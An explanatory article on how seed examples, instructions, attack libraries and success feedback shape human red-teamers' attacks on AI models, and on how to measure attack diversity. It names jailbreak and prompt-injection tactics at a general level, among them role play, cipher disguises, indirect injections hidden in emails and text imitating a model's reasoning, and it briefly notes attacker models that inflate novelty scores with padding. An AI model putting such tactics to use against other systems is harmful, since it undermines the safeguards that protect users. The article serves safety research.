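# How examples and earlier attacks shape what human red-teamers try

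## What are red-teamers shown before and while they attack?

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it so that its developers can find, measure and train away its failures. A red-teamer is someone whom a company, government body or contest organiser pays or invites to make a model misbehave. An attack is one prompt or conversation written for that purpose. Its tactic is the general method, such as asking the model to play a villain, as distinct from the exact wording and the harm the attacker is after.

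Red-teamers read instructions, often see sample topics or attacks, may hear what colleagues have tried, and usually find out whether an attack worked. This exposure may lead them to repeat patterns that developers already know, but it is hard to say how much, because few researchers have run experiments on human red-teamers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found little earlier work on how the wording of a task affects crowdworkers who probe AI systems, and their own experiment used automated attackers instead of people.

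### Who commissions the work, and for what

AI companies commission red-teaming, and government institutes now sponsor some of it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists discovering new risks and testing existing safeguards among the company's reasons for hiring outsiders. For example, outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature discovered that the model would sometimes imitate the user's own voice, which nobody had intended. Testers searching for new risks need to try different things from one another, while testing one safeguard may require them to attack it repeatedly.

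Much red-teaming work is temporary. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes project or contract work in which red-teamers are given a focus area, complete projects within it and are then paid. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), companies increasingly move the work from their own staff to outside data-work vendors, often overseas, and hackers, volunteers and ordinary users also do some of it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of earlier exercises, found no standard format. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used the first results to decide where to look next, and they followed no common standard for what to disclose.

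Developers then train models on the attacks, turn them into tests for later models, or look for the fault behind them. All of these uses depend on what the red-teamers happened to try.

### One worker, from briefing to payment

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of an early red-teaming exercise at the AI company Anthropic, on models far weaker than today's. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork.

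A Mechanical Turk worker first reads a warning about sensitive content and a short brief. The brief gives the goal of making the AI behave badly and encourages creativity. It lists four example topics, with a request to make up others. Three are a conversation about different cultures, a general chat that drifts into inappropriate remarks, and a request for help with a crime. The other, which is closer to a tactic than a topic, is to draw out offensive content indirectly, for instance by having the model speak as someone with extreme views. So before typing anything, the worker has seen both instructions and something like seed examples, which are sample attacks that show red-teamers what the organiser wants.

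The worker writes a short description of the planned attack and starts a conversation of about four turns. At each turn the screen shows two replies from the model, and the worker picks the more harmful one. The worker therefore has two chances per turn to catch a failure, and Anthropic gets a labelled pair of replies. The replies also show the worker what is working as the attack proceeds, although the worker does not know which of several models is answering. At the end the worker rates the attack's success from 0 to 4.

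Each task consisted of five such conversations, usually on five topics. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between \$7.50 and \$9.50 per completed task, whether or not their attacks succeeded. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, and those who took another task could use whatever they had learned from the earlier five conversations.

The account doesn't mention any collection of other people's attacks that the workers could consult. Anthropic set up a Slack channel for sharing examples, but it was for reviewers, who rated and labelled finished transcripts in a follow-up study.

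Anthropic used the paired replies to train a preference model, a program that scores how harmful a reply is, and used those scores to build safer versions of its assistant. It also released 38,961 attacks to other researchers. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them, so the data largely reflects the habits of a small group.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with a \$40,000 prize pool, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. Contestants wrote indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. They saw the conversation leading up to the injection and the exact harmful action they had to cause. They could try an attack, watch the agent respond, revise it and submit it for judging only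 when they were ready. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the UK institute and its American counterpart.

### Four channels of exposure

Every red-teamer receives instructions, which set the harm to look for, the permitted methods and the limits on time or length. What the instructions omit can also narrow the search. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on their models' ability to write computer code, even though the training data included code. They had considered mentioning such attacks in the instructions but decided that doing so would be too prescriptive. Crowdworkers with little programming knowledge might have ignored a hint anyway, so it is unclear from the paper whether the omission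 or the lack of knowledge explains the absence of these attacks.

Seed examples are more concrete, but organisers use the word "example" for different things. Feffer and colleagues say in one place that Anthropic's brief gave no examples, and in another that it gave example topics. Both descriptions are defensible, since a list of topics is not a worked attack. The difference matters because a topic mainly suggests a harm, while a worked attack also shows red-teamers a tactic and wording.

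Red-teamers can learn about earlier attacks from an attack library, which is a shared collection of them, or from colleagues who talk about their work. Of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues classify as individual or team work, fourteen were individual and five used teams. People working individually may still have had a chat group or public forum, which published reports may not mention. Some organisers also supply something between an example and a library, such as the "strategy hint cards" that a Korean exercise on regional stereotypes gave participants to consult if they found it difficult to attack.

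Success feedback is any signal that tells an attacker which attacks worked, such as a score, a payment or a place on a leaderboard. In exercises with people, formal evaluation tends to come after the attack, while automated attackers commonly receive a score at every step. Feffer and colleagues call this one of the sharpest differences between the two. The difference is one of degree, because people who can read a chatbot's answers have some idea of how their attacks went even when the organiser withholds scores.

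### How much the instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Three of the researchers read overlapping groups of instructions and settled on thirteen ways the instructions vary, including the expertise required and the time allowed. Instructions for people tend to be fairly long because they have to explain rules and goals to a mixed group. Those for automated attackers range from a single line to more than 500 words.

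The paper prints or describes five briefs written for people, which the authors later adapted for their simulations with automated attackers.

| Source of the brief | Words | Examples | Definition of harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Example topics | None | Crowdwork pay |
| Meta | 138 | None | Hate speech, personal attack, profanity | Crowdwork pay |
| KAIST, a Korean university | 73 | None, but strategy cards | None | \$38 and an appeal to a good cause |
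| Gray Swan, an AI security company | 159 | None | None | \$2,000 for ten hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Some | Categories of behaviour | Prize money |

The Gray Swan brief asked security professionals to break into computer systems, in competition with an AI agent, rather than to make a model misbehave, so the top of the pay range reflects a different job. The other four briefs also differ considerably from one another. Meta named three kinds of offensive language for its workers to elicit and limited each message to 30 words, while Anthropic let its workers decide for themselves what counted as harmful.

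In the wider set of exercises, some organisers relied on participants' judgement, while others supplied detailed examples of valid and invalid findings. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues list twelve manual exercises that offered monetary rewards and two that offered only other incentives. Some contests also tied the score to the number of turns an attack took, which favours quick methods.

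These figures cover only public documents. Some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without saying what they told the red-teamers. At in-person events, staff may have answered questions or given hints that were never reported. The review is good evidence that two exercises aimed at the same harm can give people very different starting points, but it does not measure what those people then did.

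### Why attacks come out alike

If a company receives two hundred attacks and most of them use the same tactic, the cause may be the examples in the brief. There are at least three other possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

Anchoring is staying close to the first thing one is shown. In psychology, the term refers mainly to numbers. People who see a high figure before making an estimate tend to guess higher than people who see a low one. Red-teamers aren't estimating a quantity, and people in this field use the word loosely for almost any influence of an early example. Feffer and colleagues prefer "framing effect", the finding that people choose differently when the same problem is worded differently. This term also fits loosely, because a brief that names a different harm changes the problem as well as the wording.

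Much of what concerns red-team organisers is more exactly called fixation, which means reproducing features of an example when asked for something new. A person may try to be original and still carry over the example's setting, structure or tactic.

Copying can also be deliberate. Some of Anthropic's workers used a template that asked for an insult about a given group beginning with a given letter, then changed the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to how Mechanical Turk workers are paid, since they earn more by finishing tasks faster. Such a worker may know plenty of other tactics but have no reason to use them. Removing the examples from the brief probably wouldn't change this behavior, but a different payment rule might.

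The target may have one obvious weakness that many people will find independently. Dziemian and colleagues identified strategies that transferred across 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and across several model families, and took this as a sign of basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They also warn that contestants could see a strategy succeed on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the result. Deliberate reuse can therefore produce much the same pattern as a shared weakness.

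Automated attackers provide clearer evidence that a target can narrow attacks. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model trained against a single defending model often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many defenders, particularly ones resistant to different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for each defender's weak point. People learn differently from a model in training, so this shows only that a fixed target and a reward for beating it can be enough to narrow attacks.

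### Why variety matters more now

Repetitive attacks have always been a poor use of money, and they are also poor training material. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model trained on a limited set of attacks can learn to resist those patterns and remain vulnerable to others. Until recently, people had a fairly secure advantage over automated red-teamers in the variety of their attacks. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work.

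GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, has weakened that advantage. OpenAI trained it to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection, by having attacker and defenders improve against one another. OpenAI then tested it on a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports success on 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human red-teamers. The contestants had divided their efforts among 13 models whose names they could not see, so they could probably have done better with all their time on one, but the gap is still wide. In the same test, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers, with no special training as an attacker and no chance to try its attacks on the target first.

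GPT-Red produced at least one tactic new to its makers, in which the injected text imitates the target model's own reasoning. Another research group discovered it at about the same time. When OpenAI replayed the contest's human attacks against GPT-5.6, a later model trained with GPT-Red's help, it counted no genuine successes. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the results suggest that a person who submits a variation on a known injection adds little.

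Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, and that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it has not. Their comparison could not test this because the scenarios were fixed in advance. GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and attempts to make a model break its content rules. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

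## How can copying be told apart from independent discovery?

An organiser who suspects that examples have narrowed a set of attacks must first measure how varied the attacks are and then find out what explains it. Most measures of variety come from research on automated attackers, but they also work on human attacks because they need only the text of each attack or a label for its tactic. Finding the cause is harder because red-teamers can submit nearly identical attacks whether they copied them or found the same weakness independently.

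### Comparing words and meaning

Self-BLEU measures shared wording. It adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation that counts how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a reference text. For each attack, Self-BLEU uses the rest of the collection as the reference, then averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\ \{x_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

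A high Self-BLEU score means that the attacks repeat one another's wording, so researchers often report 1 − Self-BLEU as variety. The main weakness of this measure is that attacks can use the same tactic in different words. For example, one red-teamer might ask for a speech by a film villain and another for a letter from a crook in a novel. Self-BLEU would rate these requests as different because they may share hardly any words, although both ask the model to speak as a wicked fictional character.

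Embeddings partly solve this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of variety is the average distance between all pairs of attacks:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of attack $i$. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated, so $D$ is 0 for identical attacks and rises as the attacks become less similar.

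However, an embedding also reflects the harm the attacker is after, usually more than it reflects the tactic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on 50 harmful requests. With one embedding model and one list of tactics, attacks with the same request and tactic had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing the tactic lowered this to 0.649, while changing the request lowered it to 0.347. In all four combinations of embedding model and tactic list tested, the request mattered at least twice as much as the tactic. A group that uses one tactic on many harms can therefore look more varied than a group that tries many tactics on a single harm.

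One remedy is to compare only attacks that seek the same harm. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead identified the directions in the embeddings that corresponded to the attackers' goals, removed them, and measured the distance between attacks in what was left. They still needed to read the attacks. One automated attacker, trained with a reward for novelty, produced attacks that seemed varied by their measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

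Attack length also affects the result. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that longer attacks lay closer together even before training began.

Organisers of one 2025 prompt-injection contest removed exact duplicates, but this catches only word-for-word copies. A similarity cut-off catches more, though Tava notes that paraphrases of the same template can fall below it. Among his trained attackers, the spread of attack embeddings fell by more than a third, yet at most about a fifth of the attacks counted as near-duplicates.

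### Counting tactics

To measure variety of tactics directly, someone has to label each attack. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$, the entropy of the labels is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of tactics. This is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy.

Suppose that one hundred attacks are spread evenly over ten tactics. Each share is 0.1, so $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ and the effective number is 10. Now suppose that 64 attacks use one tactic and 4 use each of the other nine:

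$$H = -0.64\ln 0.64 - 9 \times 0.04\ln 0.04 \approx 0.286 + 1.159 \approx 1.44$$

The effective number of tactics is now about 4.2. All ten still appear, but the collection is only about as varied as one split evenly among four tactics.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents automatically, uses two related measures. The first divides $H$ by its largest possible value, which gives 1.00 for the even collection above and 0.63 for the uneven one. This helps compare lists of different lengths, but it doesn't show how many tactics there are, because an even split between the only two tactics on a list also scores 1.00. The second, the Gini-Simpson index, is the chance that two attacks drawn at random have different labels, which is 0.90 for the even collection and 0.58 for the uneven one. *ASPIRE* calculates both for the harm caused, the injection method and where the injection was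 hidden. Red-teamers may vary one of these while repeating another.

Entropy treats all labels as equally different and ignores differences within a label. It can also disagree with embedding distance. Tava trained three copies of one attacking model separately and measured how varied each copy's attacks on the same harm were. By the end, all three had kept between 60% and 64% of their original embedding spread, so an organiser who looked only at embeddings would have judged them equally narrow. But the entropies he reports for successful attacks, converted to effective numbers, come to about 2 tactics for the first copy in its last four updates and between 3.5 and 4.4 for the third throughout training.

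### How the choice of labels changes the count

If the tactic with 64 of the hundred attacks is "role play", a second labeller might divide it into four kinds of role play with 16 attacks each. The effective number would then rise from 4.2 to 10.3, slightly higher than for the even collection, although nobody has written a new attack.

Published lists of tactics differ by far more than this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) classifies tactics into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, so the highest possible effective number is 4, 8 or 17, depending on the level used. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks under 507 labels, 377 of them under the single heading of bypassing safety training.

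The choice of categories can also change the size of a trend. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven tactics. The effective number of tactics, calculated from his published shares, fell by about a fifth, from about 3.8 early in training to about 3.0 late in training. Tava labels hypothetical framing, role play and harmless-looking backstories separately, but *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts close equivalents of all three into one family. Merging them in Tava's figures lowers the effective numbers to about 2.9 and 2.0, a fall of nearly a third.

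Giarrusso and colleagues studied 48 master's students in Rome who each red-teamed an Italian language model for two hours, producing 1,364 conversations. One conversation can combine several tactics, so the shares of conversations using each tactic can add up to more than 100%. Forcing each conversation into one category would hide the combinations. Song and colleagues label automated attacks turn by turn and divide each tactic's count by the total. A five-turn attack that uses one tactic in the first turn and another in the remaining four gets shares of 0.2 and 0.8.

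For prompt injections, a checklist may be more reliable than a single label. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) counts two attacks as the same technique, whatever their wording, if they match on four components: how the injection breaks out of its surroundings, the authority it claims, the request it contains and how results return to the attacker. Whichever scheme organisers choose, they should settle it before comparing groups, and labellers should not know which attackers saw the examples. Otherwise, a labeller who expects copying may use broader labels for the exposed group.

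### What recent studies of automated attackers measure

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, tested whether personas, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother, improve automated attacks. Their method, PersonaTeaming, rewrites seed prompts from a public benchmark. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, served as the target and judged the results. They used 1 − Self-BLEU, calculated on single words, and introduced two measures for successful attacks.

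$Distance_{Nearest}$ starts by subtracting the embedding of the most similar failed attack from that of each success. The difference is meant to capture what turned a failure into a success, and the measure is the average distance between these differences. $Distance_{Seed}$ does the same with the seed prompt in place of the failed attack:

$$d_i = e_i - s_i, \qquad Distance_{Seed} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert d_i - d_j\rVert$$

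where $s_i$ is the embedding of the seed from which attack $i$ came.

An organiser who wants to detect anchoring needs to know how far each attack has moved from its seed, $\lVert e_i - s_i\rVert$. Despite its name, $Distance_{Seed}$ measures how much the differences $e_i - s_i$ vary between attacks. If every rewrite made the same large change, the score would be 0, even though no attack stayed close to its seed. If all the attacks came from one seed $s$, the seed would cancel out, since $(e_i - s) - (e_j - s) = e_i - e_j$, leaving the ordinary distance between attacks.

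The three measures also gave conflicting results. Adding a "historical revisionist" persona raised the success rate from 11% to 28%. The word-based score fell from 0.61 to 0.51, which suggests less variety, but $Distance_{Nearest}$ rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.96, and $Distance_{Seed}$ barely changed. Deng and colleagues suggest that attacks written under one persona share vocabulary but still change their seeds in different ways.

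*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 automated methods and measured variety as the average embedding distance between successful attacks. The table gives five of the results against GPT-5.2.

| Method | How it attacks | Variety | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Several AI agents evolve new attacks | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| PAIR | A model revises its attack after each reply | 0.787 | 38.5% |
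| Crescendo | The conversation escalates gradually | 0.766 | 32.5% |
| Mousetrap | Layers of logic disguise the request | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CipherChat | A cipher disguises the request | 0.055 | 14.5% |

EvoSynth produces varied attacks that often succeed, while Mousetrap's attacks succeed almost as often but are much alike. Wang and colleagues conclude that variety does not always go with success, though they give no correlation coefficient. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that red-teamers have searched widely, and a varied collection may contain few attacks that work.

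Some of the variety scores are doubtful. HADES, an image-based method, scores 0.604 although the paper reports no successes for it against GPT-5.2, so there should have been nothing to compare. Rainbow Teaming has a score near zero and a success rate of 0.5%. If the test used 200 requests, as the half-point steps in the success rates suggest, that rate is a single success, which cannot show whether the method repeats itself.

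A simple count of different attacks can conflict with another measure of variety from the same runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recorded 100 attempts by each of several models to break into a computer system. Claude produced 28 different sequences of steps and Gemini 48, but Claude's individual commands had higher entropy, at 5.13 against 4.57. Claude ran with a setting that made its output more random, so the figures don't compare the models fairly, but they show that an attacker can repeatedly follow the same plan while varying the commands.

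### Similar attacks without copying

Tava's three attackers could not see one another's work. At first, most of their successes came from asking for harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list. By the end, hypothetical framing was the largest category for all three, with 79%, 63% and 32% of successes. They started from the same model and had the same kind of target and the same automated judge, any of which could have led them to this tactic. Human red-teamers who have read the same forums and attack the same chatbot could likewise arrive at the same tactic without copying one another.

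Separate attackers do not always converge on the same strategies. *SEMA* (Feng et al., 2026) found that each trained attacker settled into a fairly narrow style, but that different training runs produced noticeably different strategies. Similarity within one attacker's work should therefore be measured separately from similarity between attackers. A red-teamer who repeats a favourite tactic makes the collection less varied without copying anyone.

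Datasets that keep only successful attacks can make red-teamers appear to have converged when they did not. For example, red-teamers might make 1,000 attempts, 100 with each of ten tactics. If one tactic works 64% of the time and the other nine work 4% of the time, the successes will consist of 64 attacks with the first tactic and 4 with each of the others, as in the uneven collection above. The effective number of tactics is 10 for the attempts but 4.2 for the successes. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, about 3% of attempts succeeded, so a dataset of only the successes would omit nearly all the attempts.

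### Evidence that would show copying

The best evidence comes from random assignment. An organiser shows seed A to a random half of the red-teamers and seed B to the rest, then gives everyone the same target and task. Suppose the average embedding similarity to A is 0.60 for attacks by people who saw A and 0.52 for attacks by people who saw B. Similarity to B is 0.58 for those who saw B and 0.50 for those who saw A. In both cases, attacks by people who saw the seed are more similar to it by 0.08. If this gap is larger than chance would produce, exposure has affected the attacks, because a weakness in the shared target would influence both groups alike. The seeds should concern the same harm, since otherwise the similarity scores may mostly reflect a difference in subject.

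Without random assignment, an organiser can still compare how close each attack is to the seed and to similar examples the attacker never saw. If an attack is equally close to both, the seed probably had little to do with it. Incidental details shared with the seed, such as an invented name or a spelling mistake, are especially useful evidence of copying. They don't help the attack succeed, so the model's weakness cannot explain why they reappear.

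Timestamps can rule out copying from an attack library if they show that a red-teamer used a tactic before opening the library. Using the tactic afterwards is weaker evidence of copying, because the person may have thought of it alone or read about it elsewhere. The relevant time is when each person opened an example, which may be long after someone else posted it.

Comparing all attempts with the successful ones helps show where attacks became similar. If the attempts vary but the successes are alike, the similarity comes from which attacks worked on the target or which ones the judge counted as successes. If the attempts are already alike, the first ones deserve the most attention because the attacker wrote them before receiving any feedback on success. Similar first attempts point to the instructions, the seed examples or a common background, and randomly assigning seed examples to attackers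 can then separate the effect of the examples from that of the other two.

The comparison is useful only if exposure alone changes. *PLAGUE* (2025), a study of automated multi-turn attacks, found more variety in a version without a strategy library. That version also used a different planning module, so the extra variety cannot be attributed to removing the library. The same problem would arise if a company took away its human red-teamers' attack library and hired new people in the same week.

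## Do people copy the examples in their instructions?

People who write test questions for language models often reuse the wording of the examples in their instructions. Their work resembles red-teaming by crowdworkers, since both groups read instructions and then write short texts to fit them, but question writers are not trying to make a model misbehave. Feffer and colleagues compared red-teaming instructions with and without examples, but they used automated attackers instead of people.

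### What question writers took from their examples

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 benchmarks of language understanding, which are collections of questions for training and testing models. Benchmark makers usually hire crowdworkers to write the questions. They give the workers a short description of the task and several sample questions, with an average of about eight across these 14 benchmarks.

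Earlier researchers had often traced repetitive wording in benchmarks to the workers, for instance to their writing style or background knowledge. Parmar and colleagues suspected that much of it came from the sample questions in the instructions, and they named this effect instruction bias.

To measure it, they read each benchmark's examples and looked for recurring sequences of two or more words. They merged close variants and called the most frequent one the dominant pattern. One set of instructions asked for questions about the duration of events, and all three of its examples contained "how long did". The researchers widened this to "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "does". They then searched the workers' questions for the same pattern.

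On average, 72.7% of the examples followed the dominant pattern, as did 59% of the workers' questions in the training sets and 62% in the test sets. These averages count one benchmark, MC-TACO, up to five times because it has five types of question. All of MC-TACO's examples followed a pattern. Counting it only once lowers the average to about 65% for the examples and about 56% for the test questions.

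| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Examples | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the name", or "first name", "full name" and so on | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| ClariQ | "Are you", "would you" or "do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| MultiRC | "What" and an auxiliary verb | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| ROPES | "Which" and an auxiliary verb | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |
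| CosmosQA | "What" and an auxiliary verb | 87.5% | 45.1% | 38.4% |
| MC-TACO (duration) | "How long" and an auxiliary verb | 100% | No training set | 87.6% |

In Quoref and ClariQ, the pattern was more common in what the workers wrote than in the examples. Quoref tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a passage refers to. Four of its eleven examples asked for a name, and so did well over half of the workers' questions. Parmar and colleagues point out that the benchmarks where this happened had fairly many examples, so a longer list does not necessarily prevent copying.

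However, some of these patterns are so common that they are poor evidence of copying. Only one of MultiRC's seven examples followed its "dominant" pattern, and many English questions begin with "what is" or "what did". ClariQ's workers had to write questions that clarify a vague request, and "are you" and "do you" are obvious ways to begin one. Compared with the examples, the ROPES pattern was more common in the training questions and less common in the test questions, so something other than the examples must have affected how often people used it.

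The source material also affects what workers ask. Seven of the ten examples for DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, asked "how many" yards, points, touchdowns or similar items, and so did 62.5% of the workers' questions. But a worker who has just read an account of an American football game has good reason to ask about touchdowns even without an example.

Parmar and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the tasks alone explain the patterns. They argue that a question about duration can take many forms, yet nearly nine in ten of the workers' questions used the form in the examples. They add that benchmarks with similar tasks had different dominant patterns, each close to that benchmark's instructions. They acknowledge that they had no collection of naturally occurring questions to compare with. Across the 13 benchmarks other than MC-TACO, the correlation between the share of examples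 with the pattern and the share of training questions with it is about 0.5, calculated from the published figures. We would expect this if the examples were one influence among several.

### The same task with and without examples

Parmar and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, one based on the duration questions in MC-TACO and the other on Quoref. One version of the instructions included the original examples and the other left them out.

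With the examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without them. For the Quoref task, 32% of the questions used "what is the name" with the examples and 8% without. The students also used fewer question patterns when they had examples, 4 instead of 10 for duration and 5 instead of 9 for Quoref.

The 38% baseline shows that "how long" is a common way to ask about duration even when nobody suggests it, so an organiser who saw only the 68% would overestimate the copying. The Quoref result is better evidence of copying because the students rarely chose that wording on their own, and the examples made it four times as common.

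This is still a very small experiment, with 50 questions per version. In the duration task, for example, the percentages correspond to 34 and 19 questions. If ten people wrote five questions each, one person with a strong habit could move a result by ten percentage points. Parmar and colleagues do not report a statistical test, whether the same students wrote both versions, or in what order. Someone who had already seen the examples might remember them while writing without them, which would make the measured effect too small. Students of language processing may also know about repetitive wording in benchmarks and try to avoid it, unlike a typical crowdworker.

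Both parts of the study measured wording, so neither would detect the reuse of an example's idea in different words. Parmar and colleagues believe they underestimated instruction bias for similar reasons, since they counted only one short pattern per benchmark and few paraphrases.

In *LINGO*, Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023) surveyed five professional instruction writers before building a tool that helps authors find and reduce bias in instructions. Three mentioned that the examples determine how varied the resulting items are. These are professional opinions, and the survey did not test what writers do. Arunkumar and colleagues also say it is difficult for any organiser to choose examples that are specific enough to explain the task and varied enough not to restrict people's ideas.

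### What narrow data did to the models

Parmar and colleagues used seven of the benchmarks to test whether models could learn just as much from repetitive questions, in which case copied wording would matter less. They divided each benchmark into questions that followed the dominant pattern and questions that did not. They trained some models on the pattern questions alone and others on the full training set, then tested all of them on both kinds of question. F1 scores measured how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones, with 100 as the maximum.

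The gap was widest on DROP. A model trained only on its tens of thousands of pattern questions scored 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. After training on the full set, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The remaining test questions were therefore no harder than the others, and the model had failed on them because its training data contained nothing like them.

For the other six benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version of two models, T5 and BART. The table shows how much lower the average score was on test questions without the pattern.

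| Model | Trained on pattern questions only | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| T5, smaller | 16% lower | 10% lower |
| T5, larger | 8% lower | 3% lower |
| BART, smaller | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| BART, larger | 22% lower | 10% lower |

The paper gives an average of 24.5% for the smaller T5 in the first column, but that includes DROP, which Parmar and colleagues did not test with the larger T5. The table excludes DROP throughout so that the two sizes are comparable.

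Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias, perhaps because they gain more knowledge and skill before this training begins. Their T5 results support this, since the gap at least halved. Their BART results support it only weakly, since the gap narrowed a little after training on pattern questions and not at all after training on everything.

The gaps in the right-hand column also mean that the benchmarks overstated what the models could do, because most test questions followed the pattern and models usually did better on those. The same thing can happen in red-teaming. If an organiser trains a model on one batch of attacks and tests it on another from people who read the same brief, the model may appear safer than it would against attackers who had never seen that brief.

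These experiments date from 2022, and the larger T5 has 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's models would respond to narrow data. But the concern is still current. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues gave much the same reason for wanting varied attacks in safety training.

### Briefs with and without examples for automated attackers

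Feffer and colleagues directly tested how instructions affect attacks. They started with the five briefs from Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A small open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of precision, producing 45 sets of instructions.

The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with the PAIR method. The targets were five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 produced a usable response. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

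| Property of the brief | Autonomy | Physical harm | Psychological harm | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Defines harm | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Does not define harm | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Names a broad risk | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower risk | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
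| Adds one specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

Attacks written from briefs with examples had an overall success rate of 0.217, compared with 0.144 for attacks from briefs without examples. Most of the gap came from autonomy and physical harm. The gap was under two percentage points for psychological harm, and attacks from briefs with examples did slightly worse against two of the five targets.

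Definitions of harm were associated with a lower attack success rate (0.151 compared with 0.187), except for physical harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary that may trigger a refusal. They did not test this explanation.

The precision of the wording had a less regular effect. The broadest wording did best overall, the middle level did worst, and the most specific level fell in between. The most specific wording did best for psychological harm, but for physical harm, success fell as the wording became more precise, most sharply for GLM-5.2, the largest open-weight target. Attacks on it succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad wording and about 5% of the time with either of the narrower ones. Naming a severe physical harm probably led to attacks that the model detected and refused.

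The researchers assigned the levels of precision, so this part of the study is an experiment. But the levels also differ in subject. For autonomy, the broad version concerned people's control over their own decisions and identity, the narrower one concerned copyright, and the specific one added a request for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. A change in success between the broad and narrower versions could come from the new subject as easily as from the greater precision.

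### Why five templates are too few

Each rewritten brief in Feffer and colleagues' study kept the structure of its original, including whether it had examples. The 18 sets of instructions with examples therefore all came from two templates, Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's, and the 27 sets without examples came from the other three.

These templates differ in many other ways. Anthropic's includes a request for creativity and open questions. The institute's is more than twice as long as any of the others and is written for readers who are good at breaking AI agents. Any of these features could have raised the success rate. Anthropic's examples are also only topics, not worked attacks.

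Five templates can establish little about the effect of examples. If examples had no effect and the templates ranked as they did for unrelated reasons, the two with examples would still take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two templates out of five. Running thousands more attacks from the same five templates would not change this.

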